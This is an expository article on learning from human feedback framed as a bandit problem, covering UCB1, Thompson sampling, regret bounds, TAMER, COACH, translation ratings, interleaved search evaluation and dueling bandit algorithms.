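# Learning from Human Feedback as a Bandit Problem: Exploration, Choice of Queries and What Raters Must Supply

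## What a bandit learner does and what it asks of a rater

Learning from human feedback is a family of machine learning methods that use people's judgements of a system's behaviour instead of a programmed measure of success. A person may press a button to praise a robot, click on a search result, or say which of two chatbot answers is better. Developers use such judgements to train language models to give responses that people prefer.

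A multi-armed bandit is a mathematical model of repeated choice under uncertainty. A learner picks one of several options, sees how well that option turned out, and picks again, without ever seeing what the others would have yielded. In learning from human feedback, the options are the learner's own outputs and a person judges the one it picks, so learning takes up people's time. We can learn a good deal from bandit theory about how many judgments the learner needs, but rather less about whether people can give the kind of judgments the theory assumes.

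### The bandit problem

The name "bandit" comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. A gambler faces a row of machines with unknown payouts and can find the best one only by playing. In the standard version, as defined by Slivkins (2019) in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, a learner has K options, called arms or actions, and T rounds. In each round, the learner picks one arm and observes only that arm's reward, which is between 0 and 1. Each arm has its own fixed reward distribution, unknown to the learner, and each pick is an independent draw from it. On a news site, the arms might be headlines, with a reward of 1 for a click and 0 for no click. Large technology companies use bandit algorithms for news recommendation, pricing and advertising, as Lattimore and Szepesvári note in *Bandit Algorithms*.

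The learner gets feedback only on the arm it picks, so it has to try arms that look worse to find out whether they are. This is called exploration, and picking the arm that looks best so far is called exploitation. The learner can do only one of them in each round.

The learner often sees some information before it chooses an arm, such as a visitor's location. This information is called the context. The best arm may depend on the context, so the learner looks for a good policy, which is a rule that assigns arms to contexts. For a language model, the context is the prompt and each arm is a possible response.

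The usual yardstick is regret, the total reward lost by not having chosen the best action from the start. If M is the mean reward of the best arm and μ(a) the mean reward of arm a, then after T rounds with choices a₁, a₂ and so on,

R(T) = M·T − [μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_T)].

If the best arm has an average reward of 0.6 and another has 0.4, choosing the second a hundred times adds 20 to the regret. Regret is the wrong measure for some purposes. When a company pays annotators to judge responses in private, a bad response takes up one annotator's time, and only the quality of the final choice matters. Theorists call this variant pure exploration, or best-arm identification when the aim is to find the single best arm. When the judges are customers, each bad response is itself a loss, which regret measures.

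William R. Thompson proposed the first bandit algorithm in 1933, for dividing effort between two options in clinical trials, according to *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017). The statistician Herbert Robbins gave the bandit problem its modern form in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments* (1952). He imagined two coins of unknown bias and a dollar for every head. One simple rule is to keep the same coin after a head and switch after a tail. He calculated that in the long run this rule earns at most 17.2 cents less per toss than always tossing the better coin, while choosing a coin at random and sticking to it can lose as much as 50 cents per toss on average. He then showed that the loss per toss can shrink to zero in the long run if the player tosses whichever coin has the better average so far, except on preset, increasingly rare tosses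 reserved for trying each coin.

### How two algorithms choose

Without forced trials, a learner can get stuck on an inferior arm. Russo and colleagues simulated three arms with success rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, in 10,000 runs of 1,000 rounds each. A greedy learner always picks the arm with the highest estimate. If it starts with the worst arm and succeeds twice, its estimate for that arm rises above 0.5, the starting estimate for the other two, and it may never try them. One remedy, epsilon-greedy, picks an arm at random in a small share of rounds, but it keeps trying arms that the data have already ruled out.

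The upper confidence bound rule directs exploration to where the data are thin. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, gave the standard version, UCB1:

1. Play every arm once.
2. After t rounds, compute for each arm its average reward so far plus √(2 ln t / n), where n is the number of times the learner has played that arm.
3. Play the arm with the highest total, record the reward, and return to step 2.

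The added term is a margin for uncertainty. It shrinks as the learner plays an arm more often and grows slowly while the learner plays other arms. The learner can therefore choose an arm either because its average is high or because there is little data on it. If the arm's total was too high, playing it corrects the error. This is why the approach is called optimism.

In an example from Russo and colleagues, arm 1 has succeeded in 600 of 1,000 tries, arm 2 in 400 of 1,000, and arm 3 in 2 of 5. A greedy learner chooses arm 1, probably forever. The UCB1 totals are about 0.72, 0.52 and 2.14, so UCB1 chooses arm 3. Its total exceeds the largest possible reward because five trials leave its success rate very uncertain. If arm 3 kept succeeding 40% of the time, UCB1 would try it about 140 more times before returning to arm 1.

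Thompson sampling handles the same uncertainty by drawing at random. For yes-or-no rewards, the learner keeps two counts per arm, S successes and F failures. In each round it draws a plausible success rate for each arm from the Beta(S+1, F+1) distribution, which centres close to the observed rate and narrows as data accumulate. It plays the arm with the largest draw and adds the result to that arm's counts. In the case above, Thompson sampling picks arm 1 with probability 0.82, arm 3 with 0.18 and arm 2 practically never. Given the data and no prior opinion, these are also the probabilities that each arm is the best. In the simulations with success rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, it had settled on the best arm by the last round in the great majority of runs.

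When answers are slow to arrive, UCB1 will mostly repeat the same choice until it gets a new result, because it involves no randomness. Thompson sampling makes fresh random draws each time, so its choices still vary between results.

### How fast regret grows

A learner that can lock on to a wrong arm has regret proportional to T, because it keeps losing the same amount every round. Better algorithms are guaranteed slower regret growth, and two rates are common.

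The first is logarithmic. Auer and colleagues proved that if a worse arm's mean reward is Δ below the best arm's, UCB1 plays the worse arm, on average, at most about 8 ln T / Δ² times in T rounds. Over 100,000 rounds, this limit is about 1,000 plays for an arm that succeeds 60% of the time when the best succeeds 90% of the time, and about 9,200 plays when the rates are 45% and 55%. Multiplying T by ten adds a fixed amount to each limit. Tze Leung Lai and Robbins had shown in 1985 that logarithmic growth is the best possible. A rule that does well on every problem must keep returning to each worse arm, and must do so more often when that arm's rewards are harder to tell from the best arm's.

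The second rate is the square root of T. The logarithmic bound on regret contains 1/Δ, so it becomes useless when two arms are nearly tied. But choosing the worse of two such arms loses little reward per round, and Slivkins balances this small loss against the growth of 1/Δ to get a regret bound of order √(KT log T) for UCB1, whatever the arms' mean rewards are. He also proves that no algorithm can guarantee better than order √(KT). *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) gives a bound of order √(KT ln T) for Thompson sampling. Under square-root growth, a hundred times as many rounds produce ten times the regret, and the average loss per round falls as 1/√T. Halving that average takes four times as many rounds, which with human feedback means four times as many answers.

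Both bounds grow with the number of arms K, and a language model has more possible responses than anyone could try. Bounds that avoid this problem assume some structure in the reward, and are reliable only to the extent that the assumption is accurate. For example, if the reward is a linear function of d known features of an arm, feedback on one arm is also evidence about others, and the bounds depend on d instead of K.

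### Ratings, comparisons and the timing of answers

A rating places one output on a scale, such as a thumbs-up or four stars out of five. It fits the standard bandit because the rating can serve as the reward. But one rater may give four stars where another would give three, and a rater's own standard can drift over an afternoon. In a comparison, the rater sees two outputs and picks the better one. Web search gave theorists a reason to prefer comparisons. Slivkins observes that a numerical score only crudely represents a user's satisfaction with a page of results, while there are much more reliable ways to measure which of two pages is better. When a learner picks two actions and sees only which one was preferred, the problem is called a dueling bandit.

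To turn comparisons back into rewards, most work relies on the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that each output has a hidden reward r, and that

P(rater prefers a to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))).

Equal rewards give 50%, a difference of 0.2 gives 55%, and a difference of 1.1 gives 75%. Only differences enter the formula, so adding the same amount to every reward changes nothing, and we can't tell from comparisons alone whether both outputs are bad. In the model, the rates at which raters prefer a to b and b to c also determine the rate at which they prefer a to c. If the first two are 75%, the third is 90%, but real raters may not fit this pattern.

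Learners also differ in when they receive labels. An offline learner works from a fixed set of labels collected beforehand and cannot get labels for anything the set leaves out. An online learner receives labels while its policy changes, so each label can affect the next query, as in the standard bandit. A batched learner collects a set of labels, updates its policy, and then collects another set with the new policy.

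Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) for language models usually starts with a model that can already write passable responses. Raters compare pairs of its responses to the same prompt. Developers fit a reward model to those comparisons, commonly with the Bradley–Terry formula, to predict how good a response is. They then train the language model to produce responses that score highly, with a penalty for moving far from the original model. In bandit terms, RLHF learns a policy from comparisons, with prompts as contexts and responses as arms.

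### How many answers a preference takes

Suppose a learner has two responses to one prompt and wants to know whether people prefer the first. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent, bounded observations is likely to stray from its true value, and Auer and colleagues use a bound of this kind to set UCB1's margin. For n independent answers, the probability that the observed share of votes misses the true share by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2nε²). Setting this to 5%, for 95% confidence, gives

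n = ln 40 / (2ε²).

If people favour the first response 55 to 45, the split differs from even by ε = 0.05, and settling which response they prefer takes about n = 738 answers. If they favour it 75 to 25, ε is 0.25 and n is about 30.

These figures may be too high or too low. Hoeffding's inequality covers every kind of bounded observation and is therefore cautious; the normal approximation would put the close case nearer 385 answers. But 738 answers make the margin of error exactly as wide as the gap between 55% and an even split. In about half of such polls, the observed share would fall a little under 55%, and an even split would remain possible. An experimenter who wanted to be nearly sure of ruling it out would halve the margin, which takes about 2,950 answers. The close case needs 25 times as many answers as the clear one by any of these calculations, because the number of answers grows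 with the inverse square of the gap.

The calculation assumes that the answers are independent, but one person asked the same question 740 times would mostly repeat remembered answers. The calculation also covers only one pair of responses to one prompt, so practical systems use a reward model to pool answers across prompts.

The bandit model makes five demands on the people who supply its feedback.

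1. Number of answers. The count rises steeply as options become closer in quality, and it rises with the number of options unless an answer about one also informs the learner about others.
2. Form. Someone has to decide whether raters will score outputs one at a time or compare them, and whether their answers can stand in for a reward. Comparisons ask less of a rater's sense of scale, but each one takes two outputs and yields only a difference.
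3. Consistency. The same output should draw the same average verdict throughout. Auer and colleagues note that their main results survive some dependence between answers, provided the expected answer stays the same whatever came before, so a rater whose standards drift falls outside them. Plain carelessness only costs more labels: if one answer in five is a coin toss, a 55:45 preference looks like 54:46, and the 738 answers become about 1,150.
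4. Speed. UCB1 and Thompson sampling both update after every reward. A click can come back within seconds, but a careful verdict on a long piece of writing cannot, and a learner that goes on choosing in the meantime is working from old information.
5. Competence on the outputs shown. Exploration sends raters the outputs about which the learner knows least, and these may be strange or hard to judge. Random mistakes average out over many answers. A mistake that most raters share does not, and a learner that collects more of their answers only becomes more certain of the wrong arm.

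## Treating a person's praise or rating as the reward, 2008–2018

The simplest way to bring a person into a bandit problem is to use their signal as the reward and change nothing else in the algorithm. Researchers tried this with game-playing programs and robots, whose trainers pressed buttons to give praise or blame, and later with translation systems, whose users gave star ratings. The learning rules mostly worked, but the signals often were not rewards in the sense used in bandit theory.

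### TAMER: predicting the trainer's signal

Bandit problems are part of reinforcement learning, in which an action can also change the situation the learner faces next. The learner tries to maximise its total reward over time and usually discounts later rewards, counting them somewhat less than immediate ones. Early systems fed people's signals directly into such learners. One was Cobot, a program that Charles Isbell and colleagues ran in an online chat room in 2001.

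Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, proposed that the agent should maximise only the immediate signal. Their reason was that a trainer who praises a move has already thought about where it leads, so the agent need not work this out again. TAMER stands for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement. The general version, which Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, set out, repeats three steps:

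1. Read the trainer's signal since the last time step. If it is not zero, compare it with the signal that the model predicted, and adjust the model to shrink the error. Ignore a zero, because the trainer may have stopped watching.
2. Observe the new situation and predict the trainer's signal for each available action.
3. Take the action with the highest prediction.

TAMER's setup is close to a contextual bandit. The situation is the context, the available moves are the arms, and the agent receives a signal only for the move it made. The remaining difference is that each move affects the next context, and TAMER relies on the trainer to take this into account when judging a move.

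TAMER in this form is greedy, so it could get stuck on an inferior action. But the trainer can keep punishing that action until the agent predicts a higher signal for another action and tries that instead. Knox and Stone found this sufficient for their tasks, without a separate exploration rule. They add that it fails when the trainer does not know of some good actions or cannot judge them.

In Tetris, TAMER agents, which learned from human signals, cleared about 66 lines per game by their third game. The best of the four earlier methods that Knox and Stone list for comparison cleared 5 at that stage. But those methods kept improving without a person present, and one averaged more than 586,000 lines after 3,000 games. Nothing in the experiment suggests that human signals could have raised the TAMER agents' scores that high.

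*Deep TAMER* (2017), which modeled the trainer with a neural network, collected about 1,000 feedback signals in a 15-minute session, or more than one a second. It stored them all and trained on them repeatedly.

### COACH: praise relative to current behaviour

Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as an agent improves, but did not test it. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested the idea in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* by asking online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without stepping on green ones. The workers scored every step on a slider from −50 to 50. For the first two rounds, the dog behaved in one of three preset ways: a "bad" dog walked straight across the green squares, an "alright" dog made a detour around them, and a "good" dog took the shortest route that avoided them. In the third round,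 every dog made the detour.

People who had been training a bad dog gave the first step of that detour an average of +9.8, while those with an alright dog gave it −18.3 and those with a good one −10.8. Whether they praised or blamed the same step depended on what the dog had done before.

Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), therefore reads the signal as a judgement relative to the agent's present policy. The formal quantity is the advantage,

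A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where Q(s, a) is the total future reward expected from taking action a in situation s and following the current policy afterwards, and V(s) is the total expected from following the current policy throughout. Suppose three actions are worth 0, 5 and 10. While the agent nearly always takes the worst, V is about 0 and the middle action has an advantage of +5. Once the agent has switched to the best, V is about 10 and the middle action has an advantage of −5. The advantage of the best action meanwhile shrinks from 10 to 0, much as a trainer stops praising a dog for something it now always does.

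COACH changes the policy directly, without modelling the trainer. It makes the action just taken more likely after praise and less likely after blame, in proportion to the signal. If the signals equal on average the action's advantage, meaning how much better it is than what the policy would do on average, the policy converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves. But the advantage depends on the policy, which trainers cannot see and have to guess from what the agent does.

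MacGlashan and colleagues used a small wheeled robot to show how the two readings differ. With TAMER, they trained it to stay still when it saw a ball, using many rapid rewards that added up to a large signal, and to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When it saw both, it correctly stayed still. They then rewarded it once for staying, and it drove forward, because TAMER treated the single reward as a new estimate of the value of staying, and this was lower than the estimate for driving forward. Under COACH, any reward for staying makes staying more likely.

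With COACH, the robot learned five behaviours in under two minutes each, but with TAMER it learned only the three simpler ones. The trainer was one of the paper's authors and used strategies that suit COACH, so the demonstration is weak evidence of how well an untrained person would do.

The dog experiment also points to a problem for standard bandit algorithms. If a trainer praises the best action less as the learner adopts it, that action's average reward falls, and UCB1 may switch to a worse one.

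### Reward as communication

A learner that does look ahead can go wrong in another way. Suppose a dog has to cross a yard divided into a three-by-three grid of squares, from the bottom left corner to a house at the top right, by going up the left side and then along the top. The other four squares are flower bed. The owner gives +0.5 for each correct step, including any step from the flower bed onto the path, and −0.5 for each wrong one.

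The direct route takes four steps, earns a total reward of 2 and ends the exercise. The dog can also walk in a loop, going up twice, right, down twice through the flower bed, and left to where it started. Four steps of the loop earn praise and two earn scolding, so each lap brings a net +1. A learner that maximises total reward and does not discount future rewards heavily will keep circling and never enter the house. A learner that considers only the next signal, like TAMER, takes the praised step on every square and reaches the house.

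People do reward in this way. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) had 39 online participants respond to 24 single moves in such a yard, on a scale from −1 (a mild shock) to +1 (treats). Their responses to the moves in the lap summed to +1.20 on average, and the sum was positive for 36 of the 39. In a second experiment, 37 people trained a single dog that appeared to improve over several days. They gradually praised correct steps less, but the lap's average total was still +0.67 at the end.

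Ho and colleagues conclude that people use reward to communicate. A teacher gives a treat to tell the learner that a step was right, and expects the learner to work out the intended behaviour from many such messages. A longer paper, *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019), tested this with programs that actually learned from their trainers. Each of 180 people trained one program for ten short sessions. Some programs maximised reward, and others used each signal as evidence about which behaviour the trainer had in mind.

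People taught the second sort of program the whole task. The reward-maximising programs learned to stay on the path but did not reliably enter the house, and their trainers did not cut the rewards that the programs were exploiting. The task was not too hard, because simulated trainers who gave a large reward for arriving and punished steps backwards could teach every program. The participants did not reward that way, even when they could see their own approach failing.

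Looking only one step ahead does not fully solve the problem. In the first experiment, 16 of the 39 participants praised a dog for any step that stayed on the path, even one leading away from the house. With such a trainer, a learner that looks one step ahead would struggle to tell forwards from backwards. Planning further ahead would be worse, because the learner could then earn praise indefinitely by walking back and forth. VI-TAMER, a later variant described in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), does plan for accumulated human reward, so it depends on the trainer not creating such loops.

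### One translation, one rating

Reward loops cannot arise when a person rates a single finished output and the interaction ends. This is the case in machine translation, where the source sentence is the context, each possible translation is an arm, and the user sees and rates one of them. Researchers call the problem bandit structured prediction, because the output has many linked parts but the learner gets only one score for the whole. In 2016, Artem Sokolov, Julia Kreutzer, Stefan Riezler and Christopher Lo introduced an online version for translation, in which the system updates after every rating by an amount proportional to the score.

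In machine translation, each possible translation is an arm, and there are far too many to try them all. Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, calculate that a twenty-word sentence has about 10^94 possible translations when the vocabulary holds 50,000 words. They start from a system already trained on human translations, which puts most of its probability on sensible output, and explore by sampling from it. For each sentence, the system samples one translation and receives a rating, and a second network predicts what rating to expect. The system then raises the probability of the words it chose if the rating beat the prediction, and lowers it if the rating fell short. The rating minus the prediction is again an estimate of the advantage, which COACH assumes the trainer supplies directly.

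The ratings in this study came from BLEU rather than from people. BLEU is an automatic score for how closely a translation's wording matches a human reference. With undistorted ratings, one pass over about 167,000 German sentences raised the average score for single sentences by 2.8 points, from 38.3 on a 100-point scale. On new sentences, a version of BLEU calculated over the whole test set rose by 1.8 points. Nguyen and colleagues then distorted the ratings in three ways that imitate human raters.

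- Coarse ratings. Rounding to six or more levels cost nothing. With only two levels, good and bad, the system still gained at least a point.
- Skewed ratings. A harsh rater marks down everything except the best work, and a generous one marks everything up. For most degrees of skew, the system kept at least 90% of its gain. Only extreme harshness, which turned a score of 0.3 into about 0.008, did serious damage, cutting the gain by up to 35%.
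- Noisy ratings. The noise followed real crowd workers' ratings of 7,200 sentences, where a translation averaging 50 out of 100 could easily get anything from 20 to 80. A fifth of that noise did no harm, but the full amount cut the gain by about 30%.

Rounding and skew may have done less harm than noise because they preserve the order of translations by quality, apart from ties. But even the noise in this simulation was centred on the true score, so it tended to cancel out over many ratings. The simulation did not include ratings with little or no relation to quality.

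### Star ratings from eBay

eBay collected such ratings by showing its Spanish-speaking customers machine translations of English product titles and letting them give one to five stars. This produced feedback at almost no cost, as the thumbs-up button in a present-day assistant does. Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018) worked with 148,000 ratings of 69,412 titles in *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* Half of the titles had five stars.

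Three bilingual annotators rated 1,000 of the titles again, and their average scores had no correlation with the customers' (−0.05). The annotators may have caused some of this mismatch, since they also agreed poorly with one another, at 0.12 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Another three annotators, who only judged whether a customer's rating was reasonable, accepted 42% of the ratings, mostly the high ones. One title, for bean seeds, got one star from customers and 4.7 from the first three annotators. The customers may have been rating the picture, the product or the delivery, which the site could not distinguish from a rating of the title.

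Training on the star ratings did not improve the translation system. Its BLEU score was 28.4 before training and 28.2 after, and shuffling the ratings at random among the translations gave the same result. A more elaborate method, which also fitted a reward model to the ratings, raised the predicted customer rating but did not improve the translations, because the reward model overrated some that had major faults.

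The stars added nothing when the system was trained to imitate only the titles with five stars. This training raised BLEU to 34.4, but imitating an equally large random selection gave 34.2, and imitating all the titles gave 34.5. The gain came from training on product titles, which were new to the system. Clicks in the site's search results were more useful than stars once the researchers rewarded words in a clicked title that matched the shopper's query.

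### Five-point ratings against pairwise judgements

The eBay failure left open whether people can rate translations reliably under better conditions, and whether they would find comparisons easier. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) tested both questions in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*. They took 400 sentences from German transcripts of TED talks, each with two English translations from different systems. Sixteen students fluent in both languages rated the 800 translations one at a time on a five-point scale. Fourteen others compared the two translations of each sentence and chose the better one or expressed no preference. A quarter of the items appeared twice, to check whether each rater gave consistent answers.

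Krippendorff's α measures agreement here, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. The last two rows are about what a machine could learn from the answers.

| | Five-point ratings | Pairwise judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between raters | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| The same, after standardising each rater's scores | 0.28 | not possible |
| The same, keeping only self-consistent raters | 0.51 (8 raters, standardised) | 0.39 (5 raters) |
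| Average agreement of raters with themselves | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Correlation of reward model with translation error (lower is better) | −0.22 | −0.13 |
| BLEU gain after training on the reward model | 1.1 | 0.8 |

Raters agreed with one another no more when comparing two translations than when rating them on a five-point scale. Each rater seemed more self-consistent when comparing, but with so few raters the difference could be chance. The students found comparing slightly easier, at 5.7 against 4.8 on a ten-point scale of ease. Comparisons were hardest when the two translations were similar or similarly bad. Five-point ratings were hardest when a rater had to weigh different kinds of error or judge a long sentence with one serious mistake.

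Standardising subtracts a rater's average from each of their scores and divides the result by the spread of their scores, so that a harsh rater's 3 and a generous rater's 4 can count as the same verdict. This improved agreement, which suggests that some of the disagreement came from raters using the scale differently.

The researchers fitted one reward model to the standardised ratings and another, with the Bradley–Terry formula, to the comparisons. The translation system then trained on each model's predictions. The ratings did better on both measures, although they had a slight advantage because 800 separate scores carry more information than 400 choices. Both reward models also trained on 90,000 other translations with automatic scores, to keep them from overfitting the small human set, so the gain of 1.1 BLEU did not come from the 800 human-rated translations alone. When the system learned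 directly from the logged ratings, with no reward model, it gained only 0.5 BLEU, though this was still more than eBay's system gained from 148,000 star ratings with nearly the same learning rule.

Careful raters were therefore more useful than a large number of casual ones, but standardising their scores solves only part of the problem. It corrects a rater's fixed tendency to score high or low, but it needs many ratings from the same person, which a website may not get from passing visitors. It does not correct a standard that changes during the work, as the dog trainers' did, because it uses one average for all of a rater's scores. It also cannot help if people gave stars for the delivery instead of what they were asked to rate.

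In principle, a comparison deals with both scale and drift, because the rater judges two outputs at the same moment by the same standard. The students' answers show no clear benefit. Researchers working on summarisation and general language models nevertheless adopted pairwise preferences, and *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) points out that they did so without evaluating how reliable the preferences were.

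## Learning from comparisons instead of scores, 2009–2020

The main case for comparisons came from web search, where the available scores were much worse than a student's considered five-point rating. A search engine can easily count clicks, but people tend to click on results near the top of the page whether or not they are relevant. In *Accurately interpreting clickthrough data as implicit feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) tracked searchers' eye movements and compared their clicks with manual judgements of relevance. They found that clicks were difficult to interpret as absolute judgements of relevance, but that the relative preferences derived from clicks were reasonably accurate on average.

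### Interleaving two rankings

Suppose a company wants to know which of two ranking functions, the programs that put search results in order, its users prefer. In an ordinary test, half of the users see one function's results, half see the other's, and the company compares the clicks of the two groups. Interleaving instead mixes both functions' results into one list, which everyone sees. A common version works like two captains picking teams:

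1. Toss a coin to decide which function picks first. That function adds its top result to the list, and the other then adds its own highest result that is not already there.
2. Toss again, and repeat until the list is full.
3. Count the user's clicks on each function's picks. The function with more clicks wins the comparison.

The coin toss gives both functions the same chance of the higher positions, so people's habit of clicking near the top favours neither. Differences in how much people click don't matter either, since each person sees picks from both functions.

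Filip Radlinski, Madhu Kurup and Thorsten Joachims tried interleaving in 2008 on the search engine of arXiv, an archive of scientific papers. They attributed its success mainly to users having the easier task of expressing a relative preference, according to the blog post *Testing rankers by interleaving search results* (2008). *Evaluating Search Engine Relevance With Click-Based Metrics*, which extends that work, reports that two kinds of interleaved comparison reliably reflected which ranking function was better, while none of eight absolute measures of usage, including the number of clicks, did so. *Large Scale Validation and Analysis of Interleaved Search Evaluation*, by Chapelle, Joachims and colleagues (2012), added evidence from two major commercial search engines.

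### The dueling bandit

Interleaving can show which of two retrieval functions users prefer. A company with many functions also has to decide which pairs to test, and each test shows some users worse results. Yue and Joachims (2009) named this the dueling bandits problem in *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*.

In Dueling Bandit Gradient Descent, each possible setting of a ranking function's weights is an arm, so there are infinitely many arms. The algorithm keeps a current setting and compares it with a trial setting some distance away in a random direction. If the trial setting wins, the algorithm moves the current setting a short distance in that direction.

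Yue and Joachims assumed that users' choices depend on a hidden quality score that changes smoothly with the weights and has a single peak. They proved that, under these assumptions, regret after T comparisons grows no faster than order T^(3/4). The bound on average regret therefore falls as 1/T^(1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many comparisons. It would take four times as many if regret grew as the square root of T. In simulations with 50 weights, the algorithm did about as well as a similar one that saw the exact share of users who would prefer the trial setting, instead of one user's choice.

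*The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem* (Yue, Broder and colleagues, 2009) covers the simpler case of K separate arms. A preference matrix gives, for each pair of arms i and j, the probability p(i, j) that a user prefers i to j. Since p(i, j) and p(j, i) add up to 1, p(i, i) is 1/2. In each round, the learner picks two arms to compare, possibly the same one twice. The matrix is unknown to the learner and must stay fixed, which rules out preferences that change over time.

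Because the learner sees no rewards, Yue and colleagues defined regret by how strongly users would have preferred the best arm. Let ε(i, j) = p(i, j) − 1/2 be the lead of i over j, and let b be the best arm. Then, for one duel between i and j,

strong regret = ε(b, i) + ε(b, j),

weak regret = the smaller of ε(b, i) and ε(b, j).

If 60% of users prefer the best arm to i and 70% prefer it to j, the strong regret is 0.3 and the weak regret is 0.1. Many authors instead define strong regret as half the sum of the two margins over 50%, and the survey by Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul (2018), *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits*, uses the term for the larger margin.

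Strong regret suits interleaved search, where users get results from both functions, while weak regret suits a service that offers two items and lets the user take one. In that service, the user loses nothing as long as one of the two items is the best.

The two measures also differ in how much regret exploration adds. Under strong regret, the learner avoids regret only by dueling the best arm against itself, which gives it no new information. It must keep trying other duels in case it has the wrong arm, so its regret keeps growing with log T. Under weak regret, it can keep testing the best arm against challengers without adding regret. Chen and Frazier (2017), in *Dueling Bandits with Dependent Arms*, describe an earlier algorithm of theirs, Winner Stays, whose total weak regret stays below a fixed limit however long it runs. If every duel without the best arm counts as a loss of 1, the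 limit is of order K log K when the arms form a consistent order, and K² when one arm beats all the others but the rest may not form an order.

### Interleaved Filter

Yue and colleagues made three assumptions about users' preferences:

- Total order. The arms form a single order from best to worst, and each arm wins more than half of its duels with any arm below it.
- Strong stochastic transitivity. If i is above j and j is above k, then ε(i, k) is at least as large as both ε(i, j) and ε(j, k).
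- Stochastic triangle inequality. For the same three arms, ε(i, k) is at most ε(i, j) + ε(j, k).

If 55% of users prefer A to B and 60% prefer B to C, strong transitivity means that at least 60% prefer A to C, and the triangle inequality means that at most 65% do. The Bradley–Terry model satisfies all three assumptions and gives 64.7%.

Their algorithm, Interleaved Filter, needs to know the number of rounds T in advance. Its better version runs as follows:

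1. Pick an arm at random as the candidate.
2. Duel the candidate once with each remaining arm, and keep repeating this. For each opponent, record the candidate's share of wins and a margin of √(ln(TK²) / n), where n is the number of duels between the two.
3. Drop an opponent once the candidate's share against it exceeds 1/2 by more than the margin.
4. If the candidate's share against some opponent falls below 1/2 by more than the margin, make that opponent the new candidate. Drop the old candidate and every arm that was losing to it at that moment, even narrowly. Erase the records and return to step 2.
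5. When one arm remains, duel it against itself until round T.

With six arms and 100,000 rounds, the margin shrinks to 0.1 after about 1,500 duels and to 0.05, enough to settle a 55:45 preference, after about 6,000. In a single poll, 738 answers gave 95% confidence. The algorithm needs more because it allows an error rate of only 1 in 3.6 million per pair, since it tests many pairs and a wrong final choice would add regret in every remaining round.

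Strong transitivity justifies dropping arms on weak evidence in step 4. If a dropped arm were better than the new candidate, it would beat the old candidate at least as often as the new one does, so it would be very unlikely to be losing to the old candidate when the new one had clearly won.

The expected regret is at most of order K log T / ε, where ε is the best arm's lead over the second best. Yue and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor. UCB1's bound has the same form, so when preferences satisfy those assumptions, regret is only a constant factor higher when learning from comparisons than when learning from scores.

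An ordinary knockout tournament can do far worse, because it may take thousands of duels to separate two poor arms that are nearly equal, and in each duel users see results much worse than the best. Interleaved Filter stops comparing two such arms as soon as any other arm clearly beats the current candidate.

### Six real ranking functions

*Beat the Mean Bandit* (Yue and Joachims, 2011) checked these assumptions against interleaving experiments with six ranking functions on arXiv's search engine. The table shows the estimated percentage of comparisons that each row's function wins against each column's.

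| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55 | 55 | 54 | 61 | 61 |
| B | 45 | – | 55 | 56 | 58 | 60 |
| C | 45 | 45 | – | 54 | 51 | 56 |
| D | 46 | 44 | 46 | – | 54 | 50 |
| E | 39 | 42 | 49 | 46 | – | 51 |
| F | 39 | 40 | 44 | 50 | 49 | – |

Apart from a tie between D and F, the functions rank in order from A to F, but their win rates violate strong transitivity. A beats B, and B wins 56% against D, so strong transitivity requires A to win at least 56% against D, but it wins only 54%. Likewise, C wins 54% against D and D wins 54% against E, yet C wins only 51% against E.

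Yue and Joachims write that the table satisfies the triangle inequality, but their figures also violate it. A wins 55% against C, and C wins 51% against E, so under the inequality A should win at most 56% against E, but it wins 61%. Some of these violations may be due to chance. The table has no margins of error, and distinguishing a true win rate of 54% from one of 56% takes about 4,800 comparisons of each pair.

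Their remedy was relaxed stochastic transitivity. For the best arm 1 and any two lower arms j and k, with j above k, it requires only that

γ · ε(1, k) ≥ the larger of ε(1, j) and ε(j, k),

for some number γ of at least 1. Setting γ to 1 restores the strong version for these triples, and the table needs γ = 1.5, because A leads D by 0.04 and B leads D by 0.06. They kept the triangle inequality for the same triples, though they note that their results extend to a looser form of it.

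Interleaved Filter's regret can grow with K² when γ is above 1. If each arm is most likely to lose to the one ranked just above it, the algorithm may take nearly all K arms as candidates in turn, instead of about log K of them. Beat-the-Mean, the new algorithm, doesn't use a candidate. It repeatedly picks the arm with the fewest recorded duels, compares it with a randomly chosen remaining arm, and records whether it won. Each arm's share of wins therefore estimates how it does against the average remaining arm. Once the worst share is clearly below the best, the algorithm drops the worst arm and deletes every duel against it, so that the other shares again reflect only duels against remaining arms.

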